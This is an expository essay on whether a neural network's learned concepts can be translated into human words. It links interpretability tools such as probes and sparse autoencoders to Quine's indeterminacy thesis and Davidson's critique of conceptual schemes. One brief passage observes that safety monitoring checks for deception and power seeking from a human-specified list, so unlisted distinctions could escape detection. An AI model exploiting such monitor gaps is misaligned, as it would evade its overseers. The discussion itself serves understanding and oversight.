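# Whether a neural network's concepts can be translated into human terms

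## What it means to translate a network's concepts

An artificial neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Engineers choose the network's structure and training procedure, but not how the trained network will group its inputs. A network that recognises photographs has to treat some photographs alike and others differently, and the groupings it learns may or may not match the ones people have words for.

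Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network has learned and how this produces its behaviour. Much of the work is a kind of translation, in which a researcher finds a recurring pattern inside the network and labels it "dog", "refusal" or "positive sentiment". Philosophers of language argued for decades over whether translation must always be possible and whether two different translations can both be right. The same questions now arise for neural networks, except that researchers can inspect a network's internals directly.

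### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

A network receives a photograph as a list of numbers, which give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. It passes this list through a series of layers. A basic layer computes σ(Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W and b contain the weights learned in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The output is a list of numbers called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. For a given photograph, the activations of a layer with 500 neurons form a point in a 500-dimensional space. The next layer takes that point as its input, and the last layer produces the network's answer.

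Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, keep a running total that all their layers share. Each layer reads from this total and adds its output to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. The total at any layer is therefore the sum of the input and the outputs of all earlier layers.

Some neurons stand for one thing, which is the simplest case to translate, but many respond to several things that look unrelated to a person. A common explanation is that a network fits in more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, with the directions nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis, since neurons with mixed responses can also appear when there are enough neurons for every feature. The hypothesis has nevertheless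 shifted attention from neurons to directions. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) sets out a picture in which every concept has its own vector, and the network's state is the sum of the vectors for whichever concepts apply at the moment. The picture has exceptions, but most of the popular tools rely on something like it.

The meaning of "feature" has changed as the research has developed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things the word has referred to: single neurons, directions, entries of a learned dictionary, and nodes of a circuit (a part of the network that carries out some task). A loose definition that covers all four is a pattern in a network's activations, often a direction, that researchers take to represent something.

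A researcher who already has a concept in mind can look for it with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from the network's activations. To look for "dog", she labels a set of photographs as dog or not dog, records the network's activations for each, and trains the probe to predict the label from them. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, and a flexible enough probe can succeed by memorising. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend also training the probe on random labels and counting only the accuracy above that control as evidence for the concept. To test whether the network uses the information, the researcher can delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the network's answers get worse. Because someone has to supply the labels, a probe can only find a concept that a person can already apply.

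A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rewrites each state h of the network as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The d's are the directions in the dictionary, m is usually several times the number of neurons, and nearly all of the z's are zero for any one input. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the z's, which pushes most of them to zero. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) motivates the penalty by noting that a collection of images may span many concepts, but a single image usually contains very few. After training, a person or a language model looks at the inputs on which a given direction is most active and tries to name what they share.

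A name is often available. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this procedure recovered familiar visual categories from an image model, and anatomical structures from ecological photographs, with no concept labels during extraction. The training objective does not guarantee such a result, however. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the entries of image autoencoders can be put into words. For each entry, a language model received captions of the patches in five strongly activating images, along with each patch's activation, and wrote an explanation. A language model then used that explanation to predict the entry's activations on five further strongly activating images and five random ones. The entry's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.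 The usual measures of a good dictionary, such as sparsity and reconstruction error, correlated neither with this score nor with one another. A dictionary can therefore do well on these measures and still contain entries that match nothing a person would recognise. A low score may mean that the entry tracks something nobody has a phrase for, that it tracks nothing coherent, or that the captions left out the relevant detail.

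### Why researchers speak of concepts

The usual reason for crediting a neural network with concepts is that doing so helps explain what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that explaining a network by its features means treating parts of it as representations, which are internal components whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so guide what the system does. A concept, in this sense, is a way of sorting or tracking things that a person or system uses when it thinks, predicts or acts. Having a concept doesn't require consciousness, or even belief. A system's concepts belong to its ontology, the kinds of things and properties it uses to model the world.

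Barez and colleagues similarly define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" identifiable across different contexts, and they add that it need not have a natural human description. *Position*, by contrast, identifies concepts by their natural-language descriptions. That is sensible for someone who wants usable labels, but it rules out untranslatable concepts by definition. The survey is not quite consistent. It introduces features as representations of human-interpretable concepts, but its formal definition doesn't require the concepts to be human-interpretable.

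A more mathematical approach treats a concept as a set of examples. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a unit of the network picks out one set of inputs, a human concept picks out another, and interpreting the unit means matching the two sets. How well they match can be measured. A familiar weakness of this approach is that two different concepts can pick out the same examples.

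### Content and code

We have to separate what an internal state represents from how the network stores it before we can ask whether the network's concepts are strange. Philosophers call what is represented the "content" and the form that stores it the "vehicle", which we can also call the "code". Williams and colleagues note that the word "feature" is regularly used for both, sometimes meaning a direction in the activations and sometimes meaning the thing represented, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

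The days of the week show why it matters to distinguish a concept's code from its content. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models store the weekdays around a circle and use the circle in calculation. If the days are pictured as seven evenly spaced points, finding the day two days after Saturday means rotating two sevenths of a turn, to Monday. The content is familiar even though the code is not, but someone who expected one direction per day might conclude that the model has an alien notion of time. It would also be a mistake to assume that a single clean direction, which tools find easily, must have familiar content, because it might carry something that nobody can put into words.

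Researchers can measure a network's code, but they need an argument to establish its content. On one influential view, a state's content depends on its role in the system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of two internal variables that together represent whether two facial expressions are the same, because the pair plays that role in the computation. The example assumes that the inputs and output already have content, which the causal analysis uses to interpret the internal variables. It is an open question how much the analysis could establish if the content of the inputs and output were also in doubt.

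### Four claims about translation

Calling a network's concepts "alien" can mean at least four things. Suppose an image classifier identifies wild mushrooms from photographs, and researchers have found four features in it that affect its answers.

One feature responds to mushroom caps that are darker at the rim than in the middle and that a slug has partly eaten. English has no word for such a cap, but a dozen ordinary words can describe it. Human languages also differ in which concepts have their own word. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, as Pierucci and colleagues mention, but English speakers can still say "light blue".

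Another feature responds to a certain overall look. Mycologists try to describe it by colour, gloss, texture and shape, but every description they write, however long, includes photographs that the feature doesn't respond to or excludes some that it does. A forager who works through several hundred photographs, with the strength of the response printed under each, begins to see the look and can soon sort new photographs as the network does. She has learned the concept even though it can't be translated into existing words. She may coin a word for it and teach the word to other people with the same photographs, but that extends the language rather than translating the concept into the language she already had.

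A feature might depend on faint relations among thousands of scattered pixels, with no simpler pattern behind them. People might study the sorted photographs for years and still guess at chance. The concept is unlearnable if no amount of teaching, time or equipment would help. Years of failure are only weak evidence of that, since a better teacher might succeed. Equipment doesn't count as help if it does the sorting for the person. She could run the classifier on a laptop and correctly report its response to each photograph, but she still could not use the concept in her own thinking.

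The remaining feature responds whenever a photograph shows a cap. One translator writes "cap" and another writes "facing surface of a cap". Every photograph that shows one shows the other, so both translations fit every response the classifier will ever give. If nothing else about the network or its history favours either, the concept has several equally good translations. Philosophers call this indeterminacy and distinguish it from underdetermination, in which the evidence so far fits several answers although one of them may be right. For example, underdetermination would arise if a feature had responded to every photograph of gills and all of those photographs showed the mushroom from below. "Gills" and "seen from below" would fit equally well until the network was shown an upturned mushroom photographed from above.

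Interpretability research faces a related technical problem. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) describes how different ways of extracting concepts can fit the same activations, so that the same change to a "concept" produces different changes inside the network depending on the extraction. If those changes lead to different behaviour, researchers may be able to choose between the extractions by experiment, so this ambiguity does not by itself amount to indeterminacy.

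Most of the dispute is about translation in the sense of a description that tells a reader what a feature tracks. Two weaker standards would make any concept translatable. Under the first, a phrase such as "whatever makes feature 4,112 respond" would count as a translation. Pierucci and colleagues call this designation and contrast it with interpretation, because it picks the concept out without stating its content. Under the second, the arithmetic that leads from the pixels to the response would count. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) remark in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers already have a network's exact computation and do not regard this as understanding the network.

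The literature shifts freely between the four claims. The title of Hewitt and colleagues' paper suggests that some concepts are untranslatable. But in answering the objection that existing words are enough, they grant that a long and cumbersome description may be possible for any concept, and they defend new words as shorter and easier to combine. They also describe strategies of the chess program AlphaZero, which four leading grandmasters learned, as "alien, but learnable". The grandmasters' success shows that the strategies could be taught, but not whether a long enough paragraph could have conveyed them. Barez and colleagues cite the paper for the suggestion that some internal computations have no faithful description in natural language, a stronger claim than the answer to the objection supports. Pierucci and colleagues write of distinctions "for which no adequate concept exists within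 the human conceptual repertoire", which leaves open whether people could enlarge that repertoire by learning.

### The philosophers' question and the inspector's

Three twentieth-century philosophers held views that bear on these claims. W. V. Quine held that two complete schemes for translating a language could both fit all the facts about its speakers and still disagree with each other. Donald Davidson held that the idea of a wholly untranslatable system of concepts makes no sense. Thomas Kuhn came to hold that some terms of an older scientific theory have no translation into a newer one, although a historian can learn to use them. None of them was writing about neural networks, so applying their conclusions to networks takes some argument.

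Checks on what a network knows usually begin from a human list. Pierucci and colleagues observe that current monitoring looks for deception, manipulation, power seeking and other properties that people can specify, so a distinction missing from the list could affect behaviour without setting off an alarm. What an inspector should do about a missing distinction depends on which claim is true. If only a word is missing, a longer report will do. If the concept is learnable but untranslatable, no written report will convey it, and the inspector has to train on examples as the forager did. If the concept is unlearnable, she can still locate the feature, measure when it is active, alter it and record the effects, but she will never be able to say what it is about. If several translations are equally good, two inspectors could file conflicting reports on the same network without either making a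 mistake.

Rules have to be translated in the other direction, from human words into the network's own groupings. Suppose the owners of the mushroom classifier want it to give no verdict on decayed specimens, and they enforce this rule with the feature that best matches "decayed". That feature responds to dark, wet, collapsing flesh, so the rule works as intended for most species. But a healthy shaggy ink cap turns black and liquefies as it sheds its spores, so the classifier would refuse to name it. The classifier would also still name mushrooms that had rotted while staying pale and dry.

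## Quine's view that rival translations can be equally correct

The readings "cap" and "facing surface of a cap", which fit the mushroom classifier equally well, resemble an example in Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). Quine asked how much of what people call meaning is determined by their behaviour. He concluded that two complete translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say, yet translate countless sentences in incompatible ways, and that nothing would make either manual the correct one.

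### A linguist without an interpreter

The argument starts from radical translation, in which a linguist has to translate an unknown language without an interpreter or a related language to help her. She can observe what happens around the speakers and what they do and say. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Rabbit" or "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess.

The linguist has to propose sentences herself and see whether the speaker agrees, because listening alone won't show her everything he would accept. Suppose the language has three sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". If the speaker volunteers only one of them on each occasion, she never learns that he would also have accepted "Animal" when he said "Rabbit". But to test sentences this way, she must first recognise agreement. Suppose she often gets the answers "Evet" and "Yok" and suspects that they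 mean "yes" and "no", but doesn't know which is which. Quine suggests that she repeat the speaker's own remarks back to him. If he usually answers "Evet", she has some reason to take it as "yes", because people tend to agree with what they have just said.

She can now ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and record the answers, which sample the sentence's stimulus meaning. This is a pair of classes, the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent (the affirmative part) and those that would prompt him to dissent (the negative part). More exactly, a stimulation s belongs to the affirmative part if there is some stimulation s′ such that the speaker would dissent if asked after s′, then assent if asked again after s. The change of verdict matters because a man who believes that his neighbour is off tracking a giraffe will assent to a sentence saying so all day, whatever he is looking at.

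For sight, a stimulation is a pattern of light that reaches the eyes over a short period. Quine chose patterns of light rather than rabbits because a good fake rabbit would also prompt assent. He chose them rather than events in the brain because the linguist studies usage that speakers have learned from one another, and each speaker's nerves may produce that usage differently. This second reason becomes important for neural networks.

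Stimulus meaning does not fully capture meaning in the ordinary sense. The speakers may know of a local fly that keeps close to rabbits, so that a glimpse of the fly above some moving grass prompts them to say "Gavagai" but does not prompt the linguist to say "Rabbit". The problem is worse with "Bachelor". The sight of a man's face prompts assent only from people who know he is unmarried, so the sentence has a different stimulus meaning for almost every speaker. Quine therefore gives a special role to observation sentences, such as "Gavagai", whose stimulus meanings hardly vary across a community. The linguist's translation of the whole sentence as "Rabbit" is an ordinary empirical guess, which further questions can support or refute.

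### Rabbits, rabbit stages and rabbit parts

The linguist could know the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai" perfectly and still not know what the word "gavagai" refers to. It might refer to whole rabbits, to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life), or to undetached rabbit parts. Quine adds that it could name the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or the abstract property of rabbithood. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, and anyone who points at one points at them all.

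Asking whether one gavagai is the same as another helps the linguist only if she has already translated the words for "is the same as", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. Suppose she points to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" suggests that gavagais are whole rabbits, since the ear and the foot are different parts. But if the words she translates as "is the same as" actually mean "is part of the same rabbit as", gavagais could still be rabbit parts. In a similar test, they could still be rabbit stages if the words mean "is a stage of the same animal as".

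Quine calls the linguist's decisions about such words analytical hypotheses. She cuts the speakers' utterances into recurring pieces and equates the pieces with English words and constructions. The speakers' behaviour independently supports her translations of observation sentences and lets her identify "not", "and" and "or". Negation, for instance, turns any short sentence that a speaker accepts into one that he rejects. She can also find out which sentences he would accept whatever she showed him, and which of his sentences share a stimulus meaning. She cannot identify "all" from behaviour, because the truth of "All rabbits are timid" depends on which objects the words apply to. For "all", plurals and "same", she has only hypotheses, and she can change one of them if she adjusts the others to compensate.

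Linguists will match a short native word with "rabbit" and a long one with "rabbit part", reasoning that people tend to have short words for conspicuous whole things. Quine accepts this as a working rule but denies that it is a law about how people speak. He therefore holds that reference is inscrutable, meaning that the facts about speech don't determine what a word refers to, even where they determine how to translate the sentence containing it.

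### Shifting every referent at once

The rabbit example depends on an informal claim that the linguist can always adjust the other words to fit. Quine later made the point with proxy functions, which show exactly how the adjustments work. A proxy function assigns each object one object as its proxy, and no two objects share a proxy. The translator reads every name as referring to the proxy of its original referent and adjusts every predicate to match.

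A board has three squares, numbered 1, 2 and 3, with counters on squares 1 and 2. The names a, b and c refer to squares 1, 2 and 3, and "occupied" is true of squares 1 and 2. If we shift every referent one square along, with 3 going back to 1, then a refers to square 2, b to square 3 and c to square 1, and "occupied" is true of squares 2 and 3.

| Sentence | Original reading | Shifted reading | Truth value on both |
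|---|---|---|---|
| a is occupied | 1 is among {1, 2} | 2 is among {2, 3} | true |
| b is occupied | 2 is among {1, 2} | 3 is among {2, 3} | true |
| c is occupied | 3 is among {1, 2} | 1 is among {2, 3} | false |

Longer sentences also keep their truth values. The truth value of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth values of its parts, which the shift doesn't change. "Something is unoccupied" was true because of square 3 and is now true because of square 1. For relations, the shift applies to both members of each pair. "Is left of" was true of (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), so it becomes true of (2, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 1), and "a is left of b" stays true.

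In general, let f be the proxy function. If a name n referred to x, it now refers to f(x), and a predicate P is now true of f(x) exactly when it used to be true of x. So "n is P" is true on the new reading exactly when it was true on the old one. Sentences with "everything" or "something" also keep their truth values, because every object is f(x) for exactly one x.

The two readings still agree when the counters are moved. On the shifted reading, "occupied" means "comes next after an occupied square", with square 1 counted as next after square 3. If the counters are on squares 2 and 3, "a is occupied" is false on the original reading because square 1 is empty, and false on the shifted reading because square 2 comes next after square 1, which is empty. In every position, therefore, a speaker's answers about the board will be the same whichever reading we give to his words.

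Most people will feel that the shifted reading is perverse. Some philosophers turn this feeling into a theory that words refer to natural properties in preference to contrived ones. Without an assumption like this, the truth values of all the sentences together give no reason to prefer the normal reading.

### Evans on how words combine

The British philosopher of language Gareth Evans criticized the rabbit example in "Identity and Predication" (1975). A translation manual only has to pair sentences with sentences, but Evans wanted a theory that also explains how speakers understand sentences they have never heard before. He looked for evidence in how "gavagai" combines with other words.

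Suppose the speakers have a word that they apply to white things, but they accept it together with "gavagai" only when a rabbit is white all over. If "gavagai" were true of undetached rabbit parts, they should also accept the combination for a brown rabbit with a white tail, because the tail is a white rabbit part. A translator who favours parts can reply that the other word means "part of a white animal", but the speakers also use it of huts and clouds, so he has to complicate his account again. A translator who favours whole rabbits doesn't need these complications, and his account explains more with fewer assumptions.

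According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard reply that a translator can always adjust a translation further to fit the speakers' behaviour. The adjusted translation may be odd and complicated, but this doesn't prove that it gets the speakers' meaning wrong.

Evans's test is a problem for a translator who reinterprets one word and leaves the rest alone. The test is harder to use against a proxy function, which changes every predicate together. If a translator applies the same function to "white" and "rabbit", "white rabbit" is true of the proxies of white rabbits and of nothing else, and every other combination also comes out right. Evans could object only that such a reading is needlessly complex. Scientists take needless complexity as a reason to think a theory false, and Quine and Chomsky disagreed about whether translators may do the same.

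### From physics to whole sentences

Quine came to think that readers had made too much of his rabbit example. In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), he says that "gavagai" illustrates only the inscrutability of terms. "Rabbit", "Rabbit stage" and "Undetached rabbit part" have the same stimulus meaning when used as whole sentences, so any of them will do as a translation of the sentence "Gavagai". He also gives a real example from Japanese. To speak of five oxen, a Japanese speaker uses a numeral, a counting word for animals and a noun. A grammarian can attach the counting word to the numeral and read the noun as "ox", or can read the noun as "cattle" and the counting word as something like "head of". The whole phrase means five oxen on both readings, even though the terms are translated differently.

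The indeterminacy of translation is the stronger claim that two manuals could both fit all the facts and yet translate a whole sentence in ways that are not even loosely equivalent, perhaps one true and the other false. Quine's main argument for it begins with physics, not with the rabbit example.

Quine first asks the reader to grant that two physical theories can contradict each other and yet agree with every possible observation. In a standard example from Newton's physics, theory A puts the universe's centre of mass at absolute rest, while theory B adds a steady drift of ten metres a second in one direction to everything. All the relative motions are the same in both theories, so no measurement could tell them apart.

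Suppose a linguist has to translate a foreign physicist. She matches his observation sentences with hers by their stimulus meanings. She needs analytical hypotheses to translate his theory, and Quine says that these are justified by getting the observation sentences to match. But A and B imply the same observation sentences. If the physicist says that the centre of the universe is "tul", one manual can translate the word as "at rest", and the other can translate it as "drifting at ten metres a second" and adjust his other words for absolute motion. The two translations cannot both be true. Further questions won't help, because the physicist will answer in his own language and each manual will translate the answers its own way. The linguist's own beliefs don't settle the matter either, since she may accept A and still take him to believe B.

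Quine allows that one manual may be much simpler than the other, as is surely true with "tul", and that a translator will then naturally use the simpler one. He also allows that both may be hopelessly cumbersome, in which case she may conclude that the physicist believes neither theory. The argument depends on a case in which A and B each require moderately awkward translations, at different points, and are about equally awkward overall. Quine describes such a case but gives no actual example. In *Word and Object* he had explained that examples are hard to find because someone would have to translate a whole language a second time, independently, and make the result as good as the first.

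Quine discusses a small mathematical example from Gilbert Harman, another American philosopher. Mathematicians can define the whole numbers as sets in more than one way. On John von Neumann's definition, each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 is a member of 5. On Ernst Zermelo's definition, each number after zero has only its predecessor as a member, so the only member of 5 is 4. All of ordinary arithmetic is the same on both definitions, but "3 is a member of 5" is true on von Neumann's and false on Zermelo's. Quine admits that the example is limited, because the sentence is nonsense to anyone who hasn't first decided to treat numbers as sets.

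How much indeterminacy of translation follows depends on how much of physics is underdetermined by evidence. A reader who thinks only the most speculative parts are underdetermined has to accept indeterminacy only in translating those parts. Quine thought that underdetermination extended to ordinary talk about ordinary objects. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* treats indeterminacy as a matter of degree and judges that there is probably not very much of it. The lack of worked examples of indeterminacy gives some support to that judgement.

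Robert Kirk found a gap in Quine's argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as a dilemma. If a correct translation of a theory only has to match observation sentences, then translation is already indeterminate and the appeal to physics adds nothing. If something else also bears on what the physicist means, then A and B may fit all his observation sentences equally well while he believes only one of them. This objection seems right. Two theories can share all their observable consequences, but Quine needs another premise to show that no other fact determines which one someone believes.

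### Chomsky's charge and Quine's reply

Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that Quine had only rediscovered a familiar fact about science, which is that the evidence for any theory also fits other theories. Physicists face this too, and they don't conclude that there is no fact of the matter about tables and trees. Chomsky saw no reason to draw that conclusion about meaning just because linguists also have to choose between theories that fit the data.

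Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the difference between underdetermination and indeterminacy. Underdetermination is a limit on what we can learn from evidence. Once physicists adopt theory A, they regard it as true and B as false, which settles the question of the drifting universe for them. But Quine claimed that the indeterminacy of translation withstands even "the whole truth about nature". On his view, a translator can adopt A, add every other truth about the physical world, and still be free to translate the foreigner as believing either A or B.

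Quine used a further principle to conclude that there is no fact about which translation is correct. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that if the physical facts don't determine the facts about a subject, there are no facts about that subject. Temperature meets this standard because the average energy of a gas's molecules determines how hot the gas is. But if Quine is right that two rival translation manuals can fit all the physical facts, those facts don't determine which manual is correct.

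The reply explains how indeterminacy would differ from underdetermination, but it doesn't show that translation is indeterminate. Chomsky can say that what a person means is one of the truths about nature, and that linguists discover it as other scientists make discoveries, by finding the best theory of the evidence. Yoes states a common complaint along these lines, that science has many theoretical terms nobody can define by observations, and "meaning" could be one more. According to this complaint, it is odd for Quine to object, since he did so much to discredit the demand for such definitions.

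Quine answered that linguistics is a special case. He wrote that linguists, unlike psychologists, have no choice but to be behaviourists. Children learn to speak by watching what others do and having their own attempts corrected, so he concluded that there is nothing more to linguistic meaning than observable behaviour reveals. Byrne's *Soames on Quine and Davidson*, a review of Scott Soames's history of analytic philosophy, gives a reply that looks decisive. People learn about atoms from things they can observe, but it doesn't follow that observable facts determine the facts about atoms. Likewise, a child might learn from behaviour that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, even if behaviour alone doesn't determine what the word refers to.

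Other critics object to the thesis's consequences. If a linguist's translations of a foreigner are indeterminate, so are anyone's translations of a neighbour, as Quine accepted. He said that a perverse enough translator could credit a fellow English speaker with unheard-of opinions without contradicting anything the speaker was disposed to say. It seems to follow that people don't know what they mean by "rabbit", which Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock all found unacceptable. Soames goes further, arguing that on Quine's principles no word refers to anything. Byrne thinks this misreads Quine. If there is no fact of the matter, Byrne argues, Quine should refuse to say either that "rabbit" refers to rabbits or that it doesn't, though Byrne finds that position hard to accept too.

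### When the translator has all the weights

People have applied Quine's rabbit example to neural networks. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares Quine's linguist to engineers who want to know what a network is picking out, and adds that the network faces the same problem as the engineers. His main example is an image classifier whose training photographs of wolves all showed snow, and which learned to classify snowy scenes as wolves. He takes this as a case of the inscrutability of reference.

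The wolf example is a case of underdetermination, because the training photographs fitted both "wolf" and "snow" but a photograph of a wolf on grass would separate the two. "Wolf" and "snow" have different stimulus meanings, whereas "wolf" and "undetached wolf part" have the same one. Demichelis also suggests that "gavagai" might refer to the rabbit's ears or whiskers, which the linguist could rule out by showing the speaker a rabbit with its head down a hole. Such tests can't rule out Quine's rival translations, because the things they refer to are present whenever any part of a rabbit is.

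Demichelis makes a better point when he says that someone could see all of a network's calculations and still not understand them. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that any rule for using a word needs interpreting, and that a further rule for interpreting it would need interpreting too. This might explain why engineers never arrive at a final rule for what the network counts as a wolf, but it doesn't establish that two incompatible accounts of the network would be equally correct.

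A more serious application of Quine assumes that the inspector has full access to the classifier. She can record its output for any photograph, so she can test its counterpart of stimulus meaning far more thoroughly than any linguist could test a speaker's. She also knows every weight, which corresponds to knowing every connection in a speaker's brain. Quine considered that case. He granted that a fluent bilingual may have a scheme for translating between his languages somewhere in his nerves, but replied that another bilingual could have an incompatible scheme and use each language in exactly the same way. In 1970 he added that the problem isn't one of hidden facts that brain physiology might uncover. On this view, the weights are more physical facts, and even all the physical facts together don't single out one correct translation.

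The three-square board shows why Quine might be right. Suppose a network receives an image of the board, and the inspector traces one of its units back to the pixels that show square 1, so she knows what makes it respond. A rival who prefers the shifted reading can accept every step of her tracing and still say that the unit represents square 2, even though it responds to light from square 1. To refute him, she needs a principle such as "a unit represents whatever normally makes it respond". That principle is plausible, but further measurement of the weights won't establish it.

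How much this proves depends on what it means for the physical facts to determine a translation. Soames observes, Byrne reports, that "determine" can be taken in two ways. It might mean that someone who knew all the physical facts could deduce the translation by reasoning alone. The inspector cannot do that, as the rival translation shows. But nobody could deduce from the truths of physics that a certain man owns a blue car either, and we don't conclude that there is no fact about whether he does. Byrne remarks that such an argument would make almost everything indeterminate.

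Alternatively, "determine" might mean that the translation could not have been different unless something physical had been different too. Many people would accept that two networks with the same weights, training and surroundings must represent the same things. If the physical facts determine translation in this sense, the inspector may still be unable to refute a rival translation, so her failure to refute it is no evidence that they don't. It shows that she needs a principle to get from the weights to a translation, and the principle may be true even though she can't deduce it from the weights.

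Byrne doubts that Quine meant to argue from all the physical facts, and thinks he relied only on behaviour. If so, his case is weaker for networks than for people. Quine set the brain aside because a public language consists of habits that speakers teach and correct in one another. Training corrected only the mushroom classifier's final answers, so nobody taught it its internal features in that way. An inspector therefore has no reason to ignore the weights when she asks what a feature represents. The weights may well rule out readings that fit all of the classifier's answers, for example by showing that it reaches those answers by different steps from the ones a reading requires. They will not rule out a proxy function that changes the readings of all the units together, because that leaves the arithmetic the same.

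## Davidson's argument that an untranslatable scheme makes no sense

Quine argued that a language may have several correct translations. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), his student Donald Davidson considered whether a language might have none, and argued that nobody has managed to say what such a language would be.

Davidson's target was conceptual relativism. Relativists believe that different cultures, or scientists before and after a scientific revolution, have different conceptual schemes, which are systems of concepts for making sense of the world. On their view, it may be impossible to translate one scheme into another, and what is real in one may not be real in the other.

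Davidson noticed that people who describe alien schemes do so in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that Hopi and English could not be "calibrated", yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. Relativists also liken schemes to points of view. But we can compare two views of a mountain only if we can place both on one map, and if we can do that, the views are easier to compare than relativists suggest.

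Aune (1987), in *Conceptual Relativism*, replies on Whorf's behalf that someone can convey what a sentence means without strictly translating it. His example is a sentence from Nootka, a language of the Pacific coast of Canada, which Whorf renders as "he invites people to a feast". Whorf complained that this version imposes a subject and predicate on the original. The parts of the Nootka sentence stand for boiling, the result of boiling, eating, people who eat, and going for them, with an ending for the third person. Whorf's closest version was "he, or somebody, goes for eaters of cooked food", which he called a crude paraphrase. An English reader can still tell from it what happened. The example shows that Nootka builds sentences in an unfamiliar way, but not that it expresses a thought that English can't.

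### Schemes as sets of languages

Davidson identifies a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another, because speakers of different languages may share a scheme if each language can express what the other does. He doesn't think anyone could give up language and still think, so nobody can compare schemes from outside all of them. A relativist who claims that another scheme differs from ours therefore has to make sense of a language that we cannot translate. Translation might fail totally, if no significant range of sentences can be translated into our language, or partially, if some range can be and some can't.

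A quick argument against total failure of translation is that any evidence that we can't translate an activity is equally evidence that it isn't speech. Davidson accepts the conclusion but thinks it needs better support, since otherwise he would just be making translatability part of the definition of a language. He finds some support in the link between speech and attitudes such as belief and intention. A person who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright intentionally presents himself as believing it. If we call strangers speakers, we have to credit them with beliefs that specific, and it is hard to see how we could do so without translating their words.

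A relativist will want a way to recognize a language without translating it. The usual proposal is that a language stands in the right relation to the world or to experience. This proposal separates a scheme from some neutral content that it works on, a separation Davidson calls the third dogma of empiricism. Quine had attacked two earlier dogmas, that some sentences are true by their meaning alone and that each sentence can be tested against experience by itself. Davidson thinks that philosophers who gave up both have kept the third. He finds that they describe schemes mainly as either organizing something or fitting something.

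### Organizing and fitting

Organizing a closet means arranging the things in it. Someone told to organize the closet itself without touching the shirts and shoes wouldn't know what to do. In the same way, a language can organize nature only if nature already contains separate things. A relativist who says that an alien language organizes those things differently assumes that we and the aliens pick out the same things, which gives a translator somewhere to start.

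Davidson also rejects the idea that a scheme organizes experience. If experience consists of events such as losing a button or stubbing a toe, we have already divided it up in a familiar way, and a language that organized those events would be much like ours. He adds that a language would also need words for things that are not experiences, such as knives and forks, railroads and mountains.

The idea of fitting applies to whole sentences and theories. For Davidson, a theory fits experience if all possible evidence, past, present and future, bears it out. He claims that such a theory is simply a true one. "My skin is warm" is true if and only if my skin is warm, and this statement doesn't mention an experience or a fact for the sentence to fit. If "fitting" means no more than being true, an acceptable scheme is a largely true one, and an alien scheme is "largely true but not translatable".

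This step is hard to reconcile with Quine's two physical theories, which fit every possible observation but contradict each other, so that at most one is true. It therefore seems that a theory can fit all the evidence without being true. Aune objects instead that an alien scheme might give a mostly false picture of the world, and he sees no reason to deny that it would still be a scheme. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, mentions another gap in the argument, that a scheme might relate to its content in some way other than organizing or fitting it.

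### Truth and Convention T

Davidson next asks whether we understand "largely true but not translatable", and he turns to the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski proposed a test, Convention T, for any theory of truth for a language L. For every sentence s of L, the theory must entail a theorem of this form:

s is true if and only if p

Here p is a translation of s into the language the theory is written in. If the theory is about English and written in English, p is s itself. A theory of truth for Spanish, written in English, should entail that "La nieve es blanca" is true if and only if snow is white.

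Goldberg shows why Convention T has to mention translation. "La nieve es blanca" is also true if and only if grass is green, because snow is white and grass is green, so both sides are true. Tarski excludes this theorem because "grass is green" doesn't translate the Spanish sentence. Davidson thinks Convention T captures our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth. If so, we can't use truth to recognize an alien scheme without relying on translation.

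Soames objects, as Byrne reports, that Convention T has no special connection with English, because it requires a translation into whatever language the theorist is using. An alien logician could write a theory of truth for her own language in an enriched version of that language, without translating anything into English. Aune objects that a remark is true when things are as the speaker says they are, which has nothing to do with translation. These objections succeed if Davidson meant that part of being true is being translatable into our language.

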